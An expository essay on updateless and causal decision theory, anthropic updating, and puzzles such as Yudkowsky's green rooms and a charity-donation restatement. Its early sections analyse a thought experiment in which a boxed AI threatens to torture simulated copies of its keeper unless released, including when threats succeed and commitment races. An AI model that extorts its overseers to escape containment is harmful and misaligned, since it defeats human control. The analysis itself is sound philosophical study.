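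The table below shows what keepers with different values choose when the copies exist in advance. "Before" means before there are any copies, when the keeper is sure that he is the man outside. After the threat, the keeper follows CDT. The figures in brackets are the losses from refusing and from releasing, in that order.

| Whose losses the keeper minds | Policy chosen before the threat | Act chosen after it |
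|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | Refuse (1,000,000 and 10,000,000) | Refuse (about 1 and about 10) |
| Those of the man outside | Refuse (0 and 100) | Refuse (0 and about 0.0001) |
| Those of the man outside and all his copies | Release (1,000,000 and 100) | Release (about 1 and about 0.0001) |
| His own, whoever he is | Refuse (0 and 100) | Release (about 1 and about 0.0001) |

The keeper updates in every row but changes his mind only in the last. There, "his own" losses are no longer those of the man outside but those of somebody who is probably a copy, the same shift that occurred for the selfish Dr. Evil. So updating alone doesn't produce the reversal. Choosing a policy beforehand doesn't always lead to refusal either, since the keeper in the third row would plan to release the AI.

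In his September 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists preferences like those in the last row among the problems his theory leaves open. He calls them indexical values and says they are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with them would not endorse keeping them. UDT avoids the problem by assuming the agent has no such values, but people do seem to have them.

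One reply beneath Dai's post compares the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person prefers the larger of two future rewards until the smaller one is near. In both cases, the reply argues, different versions of one agent disagree about what matters, and a rational agent would resolve the disagreement by committing to care about all its copies. This proposal is awkward to apply to the boxed AI. The keeper has a selfish reason to make the commitment if he expects to find himself in any one of a million and one positions, but not if he expects to remain the man outside. In that case, caring about his copies would make him easier to threaten.

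### When the threat depends on the keeper's policy

So far, the AI has made its threat regardless of the keeper's policy. But an AI that can run perfect copies of the keeper can use them to find out how he would answer, and it may threaten him only if he would yield. Suppose the number of copies rises to 100 million, which is enough to move even a keeper who minds everybody's losses equally. Once he has heard the threat, releasing the AI looks better, because it leads to a loss of 10,000,000 and refusing leads to a loss of 100,000,000. But if the AI threatens only keepers who would yield, a keeper with a policy of refusing loses nothing because he is never threatened, while a policy of releasing still leads to a loss of 10,000,000.

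A keeper who updates may know this and still be unable to make use of it. When he conditions on having heard the threat, he gives probability zero to every world in which the AI stayed silent, and the whole benefit of refusing is in those worlds. A keeper who follows UDT continues to count them. In Dai's terms, the AI's prediction is a calculation of what S returns when its input is the threat, so S's output has an effect there even if the original never hears the threat. (If the AI predicts by simulation, a refuser may hear it only inside the prediction.)

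The keeper who updates and the keeper who follows UDT disagree because the one who updates ignores how his policy affects whether the threat occurs. Both want the lowest total loss, and neither cares which person he is, so their disagreement is different from the selfish keeper's change of mind.

A threatener has a reason to be selective about whom it threatens if failed threats leave it worse off. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would carry out threats only against civilisations that hadn't committed to retaliate, because retaliation would leave it with fewer paperclips.

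A keeper who follows CDT can sometimes refuse a threat too, to protect his reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a response to one threat can act as a signal when the players may make or face more threats. A child may keep his lunch money from a bully because handing it over would invite more bullying. But refusing can only discourage later threats, since it can't prevent one that has already been made. A CDT keeper who will never face another threat therefore has no reputation to protect, even though a policy of refusing might still have prevented this one.

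The keeper shouldn't ignore every warning of harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Both sides do better if the victim gives in than if the threatener carries out the threat. We therefore can't tell from the payoffs whether refusing would have prevented anything. A bank that warns a borrower it will repossess his house if he stops paying has its own reasons to repossess, so a borrower whose policy is to ignore such warnings will lose his house. An AI that tortured simulated people because it enjoyed it, and offered to stop in return for its release, would be like the bank. The keeper's policy wouldn't have prevented the torture, so he would have to weigh the torture against the harm of releasing the AI.

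### An AI that predicts badly

Let p be the probability that the AI predicts the keeper's policy correctly. Suppose that it makes the threat whenever it expects him to yield, and carries it out if he refuses. A keeper who would refuse then hears the threat with probability 1 − p, and a keeper who would yield hears it with probability p. Write H for the total cost of the torture and L for the cost of release. Refusing is the better policy when (1 − p)H < pL, or equivalently when

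p > H / (H + L).

With 100 million copies, H is 100,000,000 and L is 10,000,000, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

| The AI's accuracy | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of yielding | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Yield |
| 80 percent | 20,000,000 | 8,000,000 | Yield |
| 95 percent | 5,000,000 | 9,500,000 | Refuse |
| 100 percent | 0 | 10,000,000 | Refuse |

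An updateless keeper therefore yields to a large enough threat from an AI that can't tell in advance who will give in. But with the original one million copies, the threshold is only 1/11, and he should refuse even if the AI guesses at random.

Poor prediction doesn't fit well with the story, however, because an AI with exact copies of the keeper can look at what they do. If it knew too little about him to copy him, it could still fill its simulations with invented keepers and give each a full set of memories. The real keeper couldn't rule out being one of them, because their memories would seem as real to them as his do to him. A selfish keeper who updates would have almost as much reason to worry as he would about exact copies. But invented keepers may not reason as he does, and his policy determines the answers only of those who do. If 50,000 of the 100 million simulated keepers reason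 as he does, a policy of refusing causes 50,000 more of them to be tortured, which is far less harm than release would do.

It is hard to say how many simulated people reason as he does. UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own source code and can treat links between decisions as mathematical facts about programs. Dai points out in his 2023 list that humans have no such access, and he leaves open how they should reason about these links.

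### An AI that threatens everybody

If the AI threatens every keeper regardless of how he would answer, refusing prevents no threats. The keeper's policy then affects only what happens after the threat, so UDT recommends the response with the smaller loss, which is to refuse with one million copies and to yield with 100 million. A comment in the discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares such an opponent to a boulder. It says that agents that follow UDT or its close relative functional decision theory get out of the way of boulders by default if giving in doesn't affect how many come at them.

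The keeper may not know which kind of AI he will meet. Let u be the probability that it threatens everybody, and suppose that otherwise it predicts perfectly and threatens only keepers who would yield. Refusing has an expected loss of uH, because only an AI that threatens everybody will threaten a keeper who would refuse. The loss from yielding is L with either kind of AI. Refusing is therefore the better policy when u < L/H, a threshold of 10 percent with 100 million copies. If u is 5 percent, the expected loss is 5,000,000 from refusing and 10,000,000 from yielding.

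If a keeper adopts the policy of refusing for this reason and then hears the threat, he can infer that he has met the indiscriminate kind of AI, because the other kind would have stayed silent. He will now lose 100,000,000 by refusing, ten times what he would lose by yielding, and he will deter nobody. Under UDT, he should still refuse. A defender of UDT can point out that keepers with this policy lose half as much on average as keepers who yield. A critic can answer that this keeper knows he isn't in an average case. Alice was in much the same position when she had to carry out her threat against Bob, but here sticking to the policy results in the torture of 100 million people.

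*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* is named after a possible compromise, in which the keeper yields at random but too rarely for threats to be worthwhile. Suppose the AI gains 9 if the keeper releases it and loses 1 if he refuses and shuts it down. The threat is worthwhile for the AI only if he yields with a probability above 1/10. He can therefore yield slightly less than one time in ten without attracting threats from AIs that calculate in this way. Against an indiscriminate AI with 100 million copies, his average loss falls from 100,000,000 to about 91,000,000. The reduction is small because the AI gains so much more from a successful threat than it loses from a failed one. The keeper also has to know roughly what the AI stands to gain and lose. Otherwise, any chance of yielding may make the threat worthwhile.

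### Who commits first

An AI may threaten everybody because it would have done so regardless, or because it expected keepers to yield to an AI that threatens everybody and so made itself into one. In the second case, the threat depends on the keeper's policy through the AI's earlier decision to threaten everybody. The table assumes 100 million copies, an AI that predicts perfectly, and a keeper who cares equally about everybody's losses.

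| | The keeper always refuses | The keeper yields |
|---|---|---|
| The AI threatens every keeper | Torture, costing 100,000,000 | Release, costing 10,000,000 |
| The AI threatens only keepers who would yield | No threat and no cost | Release, costing 10,000,000 |

If the keeper takes it as given that the AI threatens everybody, he does better to yield. But the AI does better not to threaten him if it takes it as given that he always refuses, provided that a failed threat leaves it worse off. Each side therefore wants its own policy to be the fixed one that the other must adapt to. The same is true in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel leaves the other no better choice than to swerve.

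Daniel Kokotajlo describes the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Each gains by committing before the others do. Who commits first depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, and has little to do with clock time. An AI that has worked out the keeper's policy and adapted to it commits second, even if the keeper won't hear from it until next year.

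Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. A keeper who adopts a policy of refusal before he knows anything about the AI can't be swayed by what he later learns about its commitments. But the AI can adopt a policy in the same way. If both commit without knowing the other's policy, they may reach an outcome that neither would have chosen with that knowledge. This is the top left corner of the table, where the AI tortures 100 million copies and the keeper refuses to release it.

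Good intentions may not prevent such a clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs commit themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different standards of fair division. Each regards the other's ordinary demands as bullying, and when they meet many years later, they go to war. Both would benefit from thinking longer before committing, but each fears the other will commit first. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad he could not bind himself.

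The keeper might try to avoid the race by refusing to look at any proof that the AI has bound itself. The AI could claim that it has also bound itself to torture the copies of keepers who don't look. But if the keeper doesn't look, the thought experiment gives him no reason to believe this claim rather than the opposite.

The comment beneath Dai's 2023 post that mentions hyperbolic discounting also uses Chicken, to argue that no decision theory can be best against every opponent. Under any sensible theory, a driver swerves if the thing in front of him is a rock. Suppose an ideal theory gave a unique answer in every game. Two drivers who both followed it would be in the same situation, so the theory would have to treat them alike, perhaps by having them toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each would then do worse against the other than a rock would do against either of them. The rock has no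 decision theory and does well only because the driver can see that it won't move.

Choosing before any observation doesn't settle who commits first, because the keeper can also learn about the AI by reasoning. If the AI is a program and he knows enough about it, he may be able to work out whether it threatens everybody and adapt his choice to the answer. To avoid this, he would have to choose his policy without relying on that calculation, just as an updateless agent chooses without relying on its observations. This idea is called logical updatelessness. Dai wrote in 2023 that it wasn't clear how to make its most obvious version work, and that he knew of no definitive solution to some problems, including commitment races. An agent that has done no reasoning at all can't compare policies, so some reasoning has to come first, and UDT doesn't specify how much.

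### What the keeper has to add to UDT

Under UDT, the keeper treats the linked answers of all his copies as a single choice. UDT doesn't specify how much their suffering matters, so two keepers who follow it correctly can disagree about whether to release the AI, as the keepers in the first and third rows of the table of values do. The keeper also needs a prior over threateners, which is how likely he is to meet an AI that predicts well, one that guesses, or one that threatens everybody. He can't replace this prior with what he believes after hearing the threat.

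The commenter who recommends caring about one's copies is working on a theory that also needs a prior. Dai remarked that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were subjective or arbitrary. The commenter answered that it does seem subjective, because an agent does well in worlds to which its prior gives a high probability, and no prior does best in every world. With 100 million copies, the prior can determine whether the keeper lets the AI out. Suppose two keepers both follow UDT and weigh everybody's losses equally, but one thought beforehand that 5 percent of AIs threaten everybody and the other thought that 20 percent do. The first expects a loss of 5,000,000 from refusing, and refuses. The second expects a loss of 20,000,000 from refusing, against 10,000,000 from yielding, and lets the AI out.

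## Twenty copies in green and red rooms

An agent that plans ahead can disagree with its later self even when nobody threatens it or predicts what it will do. Yudkowsky's 2009 puzzle about copies in coloured rooms is an example. An experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that the agent doesn't know and uses it as a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent goes to sleep, and the experimenter replaces it with twenty copies. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. The agent knows all this in advance, and its copies care about one another as much as about themselves.

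The experimenter then makes the same offer to every copy in a green room, and only to them. If they all say yes, each of them gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. If they all say no, nobody gains or loses anything. Yudkowsky also suggests fining everyone $50 if the answers differ, to give a copy that follows CDT a reason to say yes if it expects the others to say yes.

### Minus $20 before waking, plus $5.60 after

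If the copies accept on heads, they gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 in total. If they accept on tails, the total is 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52. Before the experiment each outcome has probability 1/2, so a policy of accepting is worth

½ × $12 + ½ × (−$52) = −$20.

Refusing is worth nothing, so the agent wants its copies to refuse.

A copy that wakes in a green room and updates on the colour gets a different result. By Bayes' theorem,

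P(heads | green) = (½ × 18/20) / (½ × 18/20 + ½ × 2/20) = 0.9.

There are twenty copies however the coin lands, so SIA gives this figure, and so does SSA if the reference class is the twenty copies. The dispute over Sleeping Beauty therefore doesn't affect it. The copy now values accepting at 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60, so it accepts. Every other copy in a green room does the same, and the result is an average total loss of $20.

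The agent can foresee this, so before the experiment it would pay any amount under $20 in total to stop its copies from accepting. It might do so by putting money in escrow or rewriting its own decision procedure. But once awake, the copies in green rooms would pay to be free to accept. An outsider who knew this could charge the agent for binding its copies before the experiment, then charge the copies for releasing them.

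Yudkowsky first suspected the trouble came from adding up the gains of a varying number of friends in green rooms, but found that it remains even if the copies care only about how many paperclips exist. Suppose saying yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Saying yes then has an expected value of −1 paperclip before updating and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 after.

### Giving up anthropic updating

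Yudkowsky concluded that an agent able to modify itself would stop its later selves from updating on anthropic evidence, in this case the fact of being a copy in a green room. He considered dropping anthropic reasoning because he finds arguments from this kind of inconsistency compelling, and such reasoning seemed confused to him anyway.

Yudkowsky held back because of the Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance out of disordered matter, complete with false memories. In a large enough disordered universe, chance will somewhere produce a brain with exactly the experiences a given person is having now, so somebody has those experiences whether the universe is mostly orderly or mostly disordered. If a person can't count it as evidence that *she* is having them, the order she sees around her gives her no reason to think she isn't a Boltzmann brain. Yudkowsky found this conclusion hard to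 accept, and said he wouldn't want to build an AI that reached it.

*Forcing Anthropics*, his companion piece, changes the numbers to make updating harder to resist. If the digit is 1, a billion copies wake in green rooms and one in a red room. If it is 0, the numbers are swapped. A copy that wakes in a red room and updates is almost certain that the digit is 0. A copy that refuses to update still thinks the two digits are equally likely, even though it would be the only one of a billion and one copies in a red room if the digit were 1.

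One reply in the discussion was that an agent running UDT chooses for every instance of itself at once, so it wouldn't draw a conclusion about whether it was a Boltzmann brain. It would note only that most of the good it can do by deciding well is near the instances that aren't Boltzmann brains. The agent can therefore act sensibly without knowing which instance it is.

### Whether anthropic updating is to blame

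The economist Robin Hanson objected that game theory has many ordinary examples of people whose later choices conflict with their earlier plans. One is a player who plans to punish a cheat but, like Alice with Bob, would gain nothing from punishing once the cheating is done. Hanson thought it a huge leap to blame anthropic updating for the conflict in this case before anyone knew how to resolve the ordinary ones.

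Dai answered that he and others on the forum were blaming Bayesian updating in general, not just in anthropic cases as Hanson supposed, and that the anthropic case was one application of UDT, which doesn't update. In Hanson's example, the punisher goes wrong by treating the cheating as a fact that his policy can no longer influence. Dai admitted that UDT doesn't fully solve that example, since a cheat might reason in the same way and decide to cheat whatever he predicts the punisher will do. The green rooms don't have this complication, because all the copies want the same thing and UDT can treat them as one agent. Dai's diagnosis gained support when a reader who posts as Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with ordinary people drawing marbles from a bucket and the conflict remained.

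The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky in conversation that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility. A copy in a green room would be responsible for 1/18 of the result on heads and 1/2 on tails. In the paperclip version, accepting is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so the copy refuses even though it has updated. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", though he wasn't comfortable with the alternative either.

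Another reader proposed a variant in which the experimenter picks one of the twenty copies at random, and the deal goes ahead only if that copy is in a green room and says yes. A policy of accepting is worth ½ × 18/20 × $12 − ½ × 2/20 × $52 = $2.80, so the agent wants the copy to accept, and a copy that updates does accept. Updating is therefore harmless under these rules. Under Yudkowsky's rules, by contrast, the experimenter asks copies in green rooms however the coin lands.

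### Separate bets

Refusing to update isn't a general solution, because a copy that sticks to 50 percent does badly on some bets. The discussion of *outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma*, a later post that defends 50 percent, includes a simple example. The experimenter offers each copy in a green room its own bet, which wins $1 on heads and loses $3 on tails whatever the other copies do. The table gives the value of accepting each offer, first as a copy in a green room would estimate it and then as an average total for all the copies. In the row for separate bets, the copy counts only its own winnings.

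| Offer | Estimate at 50 percent | Estimate at 90 percent | Average total if all green copies accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint decision | −$20 | +$5.60 | −$20 |
| A separate bet for each copy | −$1 | +$0.60 | +$6 |

A copy that keeps its probability at 50 percent makes the right joint decision but the wrong separate bet, and a copy that updates to 90 percent does the reverse.

*outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* replies that a copy can keep its probability of heads at 50 percent and still accept the separate bet if it cares about all the copies. Every copy in a green room gives the same answer, so accepting wins 18 bets on heads and loses only 2 on tails. UDT would handle the bet the same way. The critic who had proposed the bet found it strange that altruism should affect a bet that concerns only the person making it. He also asked what a probability of 50 percent means,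 if not that one accepts bets at better odds and declines bets at worse ones.

The reply fails for a selfish copy. Suppose the original agent is placed at random in one of the twenty rooms and cares only about itself. Beforehand, it would want to accept the separate bet if it found itself in a green room, because that policy is worth ½ × 18/20 × $1 − ½ × 2/20 × $3, or 30 cents. But if it wakes in a green room and its probability is still 50 percent, it declines. The post's defender conceded that this was inconsistent. Here the refusal to update causes the inconsistency, and an agent that moved to 90 percent would carry out its plan.

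### Linked decisions and what the copies value

Dai had met a related difficulty years before he proposed UDT. In a mailing-list message, Dai (2002) described two copies of one person who each choose between two options, with both prizes going to that person. The person gets a good television and a stereo if both copies choose option 1, or two televisions, one of them worse, if both choose option 2. Dai had thought that SSA gave a bad answer in such cases, but now decided that he had misapplied it. He also needed game theory because the copies affected each other's results, even though they had the same preferences.

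A theory of self-locating belief is thus not enough to determine a choice. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, leaves self-locating beliefs out. An agent that follows his anthropic decision theory (ADT) works out how its decision is linked to those of the other agents, then chooses what is best given those links and its values. It assigns possible worlds the probabilities an outsider would, such as 1/2 for each side of a fair coin. In the green rooms, the links make all the copies answer the same way, and the copies value their total winnings, so under ADT they reject the joint offer and accept the separate bets.

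Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the possible joint decisions of two agents. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" isn't, because two identical agents who believed it would still make the same choice. An ADT agent adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same. This extends the method to agents that aren't exact copies, but such agents may disagree about who should get most of the gains, and ADT has no rule for dividing them.

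The theory's main example is a coupon that pays £1 if Sleeping Beauty's coin landed tails. The researchers offer it to her at every waking. If she buys at price x and counts her total winnings, the calculation is the same as for her earlier bets on heads, with heads and tails swapped. The expected result is 1 − 1½x, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she counts the average over her wakings instead, the expected result is ½ − x, so she should buy only below 50 pence. Her beliefs about the coin are the same in both cases, but she behaves in the first as if tails had probability 2/3, as SIA implies, and in the second as if it had probability 1/2, as SSA implies.

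Both prices follow from Armstrong's principle of anthropic diachronic consistency, that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless the later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty works out the best price on Sunday and keeps to it on waking. Some versions have no Sunday, because a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. For these, Armstrong adds that agents with the same choices, outcomes and probabilities should decide alike however their situation came about, so the prices do not change.

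One argument for leaving self-locating beliefs out is that Beauty's choices don't reveal them. Suppose she values total winnings. If she follows CDT with SIA, she assigns tails probability 2/3 and considers only the coupon in front of her, so she breaks even at £2/3. If she follows EDT with SSA, she assigns tails probability 1/2 but counts two purchases on tails, so she also breaks even at £2/3.

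The average-valuing Beauty's price depends on whom she averages over. If she averages over everybody she cares about, including n people outside the experiment, buying at price x raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) on tails and lowers it by x/(1 + n) on heads. Her break-even price is (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n), which is 50 pence with no outsiders, about 57 pence with one and close to £2/3 with a large number. Armstrong treats the choice of whom to care about as closely analogous to the choice of reference class, on which SSA's answer depends.

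### Two kinds of selfishness

Selfish copies are harder to handle because each wants the gains for itself. A selfish copy's preferences therefore differ from those of its earlier self and its twin, so the commitment principle doesn't apply to it. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, concluded that a selfish Beauty should pay up to 50 pence, because each outcome is worth the same to her as to a Beauty who averages.

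Dai raised a counterexample in which researchers take 100 people off the street and toss a coin. They tell 99 of them how it landed and tell the remaining person the opposite. Somebody who hears "heads" should presumably pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But some people hear "heads" however the coin lands, so if a selfish person averages only over those who might be her, as Dai read the rule, the ticket is worth only 50 cents. Dai added that in an infinite universe, where every experience occurs somewhere, an agent following such a rule would never change its betting odds. Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives 99 cents. For the narrower group, he first thought that the agent would have to allow for how much more often people hear "heads" when it is true.

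The 2017 paper distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. In this example, if the coin lands heads, the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or an identical woman called Snow White, with equal probability. If it lands tails, the machine creates both. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so a world with only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty doesn't care about a second copy on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever woman exists. The table shows how much a policy of buying the coupon at price x is worth to Beauty.

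| World and its probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty (1/4) | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White (1/4) | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both women (1/2) | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price worth paying | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

Armstrong needs a further principle to get the two selfish prices, namely that agents should choose alike whenever their linked decisions and the resulting utilities are the same. A defender of CDT can object that this already assumes linked decisions matter. Armstrong suggests treating the principle as a deal that all selfish agents would like everyone to keep. Like Dai on indexical values, he thinks selfishness is unstable in agents that can change it.

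Selfishness also changes Yudkowsky's dilemma. A selfish copy in a green room gains $1 from the joint offer however the coin landed, so it says yes whether it thinks the chance that most rooms are green is 50 percent or 90 percent. Beforehand, an agent that expects to be any of the twenty copies with equal probability wants to refuse, because that policy would lose it $1 on average. Giving up updating wouldn't remove this conflict, which has the same source as Dr. Evil's change of mind.

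### Probability or ethics

Dai wrote in 2009 that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". In his example, Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, physicists have two theories that their evidence supports equally, and the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. They are about to run an experiment to test them when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is almost certainly true. Dai supposed that the experiment costs $1 and that wrongly assuming the second theory will kill one person. An agent that follows UDT keeps the two theories at even odds. But a trillion times as many people face this choice if the second theory is true, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion dollars in that case for every person it kills if the first is true. The decision then depends on whether many tiny savings to different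 people can outweigh a death.

Armstrong gets a similar result from bets on a version with a larger gap between the theories. A philosopher who adds up everyone's winnings should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many times more philosophers win if the larger universe is real. A psychologically selfish philosopher should bet at even odds.

A critic on LessWrong complained that this mostly hides the problem. He thought some anthropic questions must have definite answers, because a person who went through many copying experiments would observe some long-run frequency. Dai replied with a case in which such a frequency is a poor guide. In each round, experimenters turn one man into three, labelled A, B and C, and each guesses whether he is A before they tell him. For each correct guess, a new copy of the guesser eats a cake. The experimenters then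 delete everyone except A, who goes on to the next round. The survivor remembers having been A every time, but two cakes get eaten each round if all three guess "not A", and only one if they all guess "A". The critic called it cheating to change the frequency by killing observers. Among everyone who learned his label, a third were A. The frequency therefore depends on whom one counts, and repeating the experiment doesn't settle that.

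The charge is weaker than it sounds when applied to choices. Even if philosophers proved that Beauty should believe tails with probability 2/3, she couldn't set a price without knowing whether two wins on tails are twice as good as one. ADT makes that question explicit, but it would have arisen anyway. In the joint offer, Yudkowsky had already specified what the copies value. There are twenty copies either way, so they should refuse whether they count the total or the average.

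The charge has more force for belief. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that SIA and some versions of SSA have support as rules of belief, separate from how well they fit a decision theory. On this view, Yudkowsky's dilemma shows that a copy in a green room shouldn't act on 90 percent in the simplest way, but doesn't settle whether it should believe 90 percent. A comment beneath *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* still gives a reason to become updateless. An agent may expect its later self to be better at working out what to do, and so may not want to bind it to a particular policy. If the agent also fears that its later self will act against its present wishes, it should remove the causes, which are updating and selfish values tied to "me". This gives the earlier self a reason to change the later one, but has no bearing on whether the later self's beliefs would have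 been true.

Yudkowsky accepted that UDT gave the right answer to his dilemma but didn't adopt the theory outright, partly because he couldn't read it as advice about what to believe. For example, a copy in a green room can't use UDT to work out how surprised to be if the digit turns out to be 0.

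## Ten people, one coin and the non-anthropic problem

Psy-Kosh's version of the green rooms needs only twenty people and two buckets of marbles. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red, the other holds 2 green and 18 red, and an unknown digit of pi determines which one the experimenter uses. The twenty people may agree on a strategy first. Each then draws a marble without looking and keeps it, and the experimenter makes Yudkowsky's offer to everyone who drew green. The figures are the same as in the version with copies, and the plan conflicts with the later estimate in the same way.

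Yudkowsky first thought Psy-Kosh meant that the experimenter would ask one person picked at random, which would have removed the conflict. Once he understood that everyone with a green marble had to answer, he agreed that the two problems looked equivalent. He also agreed that somebody who draws green should be 90 percent confident that the marble came from the mostly green bucket. Psy-Kosh concluded that if the rooms are an argument against anthropic updating, the marbles are an argument against Bayesian updating in general, at least where the uncertainty is about a mathematical fact such as a digit of pi. That restriction seemed unnecessary to others in the discussion, and most later discussion uses a restatement with an ordinary coin.

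### The rules and the plan

A forum member who posts as cousin_it wrote the restatement. Ten people who all want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, he picks one of the ten at random to be a decider. On tails, he picks nine. He tells each person only whether he has picked them. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the coin and the answers determine how much the organiser donates to the charity VillageReach.

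| | Tails, nine deciders | Heads, one decider |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider says "yea" | $1,000 | $100 |
| Every decider says "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | $0 | Cannot happen |

The ten can work out a plan before the toss. If they all agree to say "yea" when picked, the expected donation is

½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550.

If they all agree to say "nay", the payoff is certain to be $700. Saying "yea" would yield $300 more on tails but $600 less on heads, so they should plan to say "nay".

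### The decider's second thoughts

Ruth, one of the ten, now learns that she is a decider. Her chance of this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so by Bayes' theorem

P(tails | Ruth is a decider) = (½ × 0.9) / (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.9.

Counting cases gives the same answer. There are twenty equally likely cases: ten on heads, one for each person who might be the only decider, and ten on tails, one for each person the organiser might leave out. Ruth is a decider in ten of the twenty, and nine of those ten are tails.

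If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, she now values "yea" at

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910,

and "nay" still at $700. "Yea" looks better by $210. Any other decider can reason in the same way, so if they all act on it, the average donation falls from $700 to $550. Before the toss, the ten would have given up as much as $150 of the donation to stop themselves from switching. The conflict arises because the sure payment for "nay" lies between the two values of "yea". With a sure payment below $550, both calculations would favour "yea", and with one above $910, both would favour "nay".

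The $910 figure is a true average over the games in which Ruth is a decider. Suppose the group plays 100 times, always says "yea", and gets exactly the expected mix of results. Ruth is a decider in 50 games, of which 45 are tails, and the charity receives $45,500 from them, or $910 a game. In the other 50 games she is not a decider, only 5 are tails, and the charity receives $9,500, or $190 a game. The total is $55,000, compared with $70,000 if the group always says "nay". Ruth's records would therefore match both her 90 percent probability of tails and her $910 average, even though always saying "yea" costs the charity $15,000.

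In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, Radford Neal discusses the marble version and firmly rejects avoiding the conflict by denying that she should update to 90 percent. He compares doubting the 9/10 to telling civil engineers that they calculate the stresses in bridges wrongly, and says that only the choice of act can be disputed. The records support him, since anyone who stayed at 50 percent whenever she was a decider would be badly calibrated.

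### Randomised and mixed answers

So far the ten have had only two plans to choose from, but they could also decide at random. In one commenter's example, this helps. Ten deciders who can't communicate earn $1,000 for charity for each "yea", but nothing if all ten say "yea". If they all give the same answer, the charity gets nothing. If each says "yea" with a probability of about 0.77, the charity gets nearly $7,000 on average.

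In cousin_it's problem, suppose each decider independently says "yea" with probability p. Nine deciders all say "yea" with probability p⁹ and all say "nay" with probability (1 − p)⁹, so the ex ante value is

V(p) = ½[1000p⁹ + 700(1 − p)⁹] + ½[100p + 700(1 − p)].

The second derivative of V is 36,000p⁷ + 25,200(1 − p)⁷, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. V is therefore convex, so its maximum must be at p = 0 or p = 1. V(0) is 700 and V(1) is 550, so the best probability of saying "yea" is zero.

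The same is true of the value Ruth computes after updating, except that the other end is higher. The table gives both values in dollars.

| Probability of "yea" | Value with tails at 50 percent | Value with tails at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 456 | 308 |
| 0.5 | 202 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 274 | 365 |
| 1 | 550 | 910 |

Randomising works badly because nine people who each toss their own coin will rarely agree. It also offers no compromise between the plan and the second thoughts, since the two calculations give definite and opposite answers.

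Because the ten know their own names, they can agree that certain people will say "yea" and the rest "nay", which identical copies in identical rooms could not do. If one person is to say "yea", the deciders on tails are unanimous only when the organiser leaves her out, and the plan is worth $355. If nine are to say "yea", it is worth $130. With any number from two to eight, the nine deciders on tails are certain to disagree, and the best of these plans is worth $290. Giving each person a different probability of saying "yea" doesn't help. The expected donation is linear in each person's probability when the others are fixed, so some plan without randomising is always at least as good, and the best plan overall is for everyone to say "nay".

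### What everybody knows

Each participant knows who she is, which room she is in and what day it is. There are ten people however the coin lands, and nobody copies them, simulates them, erases their memories or predicts what they will say. Ruth learns only that the organiser picked her.

If a journalist asks whether Ruth is a decider and the organiser truthfully says yes, the journalist should also become 90 percent confident of tails. Armstrong calls a probability non-anthropic if an outsider who exists in none of the possible worlds would assign it, or if a person would assign it without using the fact of her own existence. Ruth's 90 percent is non-anthropic in this sense. Elga's Dr. Evil case differs, because an outsider who knew everything about the moon base and its replica could learn nothing more that would settle Evil's doubt about who he is.

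SIA and SSA are not needed here either, because nobody has to imagine a random draw. The marble version has a real draw with known chances, as *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* points out in a reply to a reader, so a participant can calculate her probabilities in the usual way. The organiser's choice of deciders is also a real draw.

The restatement also rules out a conflict of values like that of the boxed AI's selfish keeper or the selfish copies. The ten care only about how much VillageReach receives, and they care equally before and after the toss, so Ruth still wants what she wanted when she made the plan.

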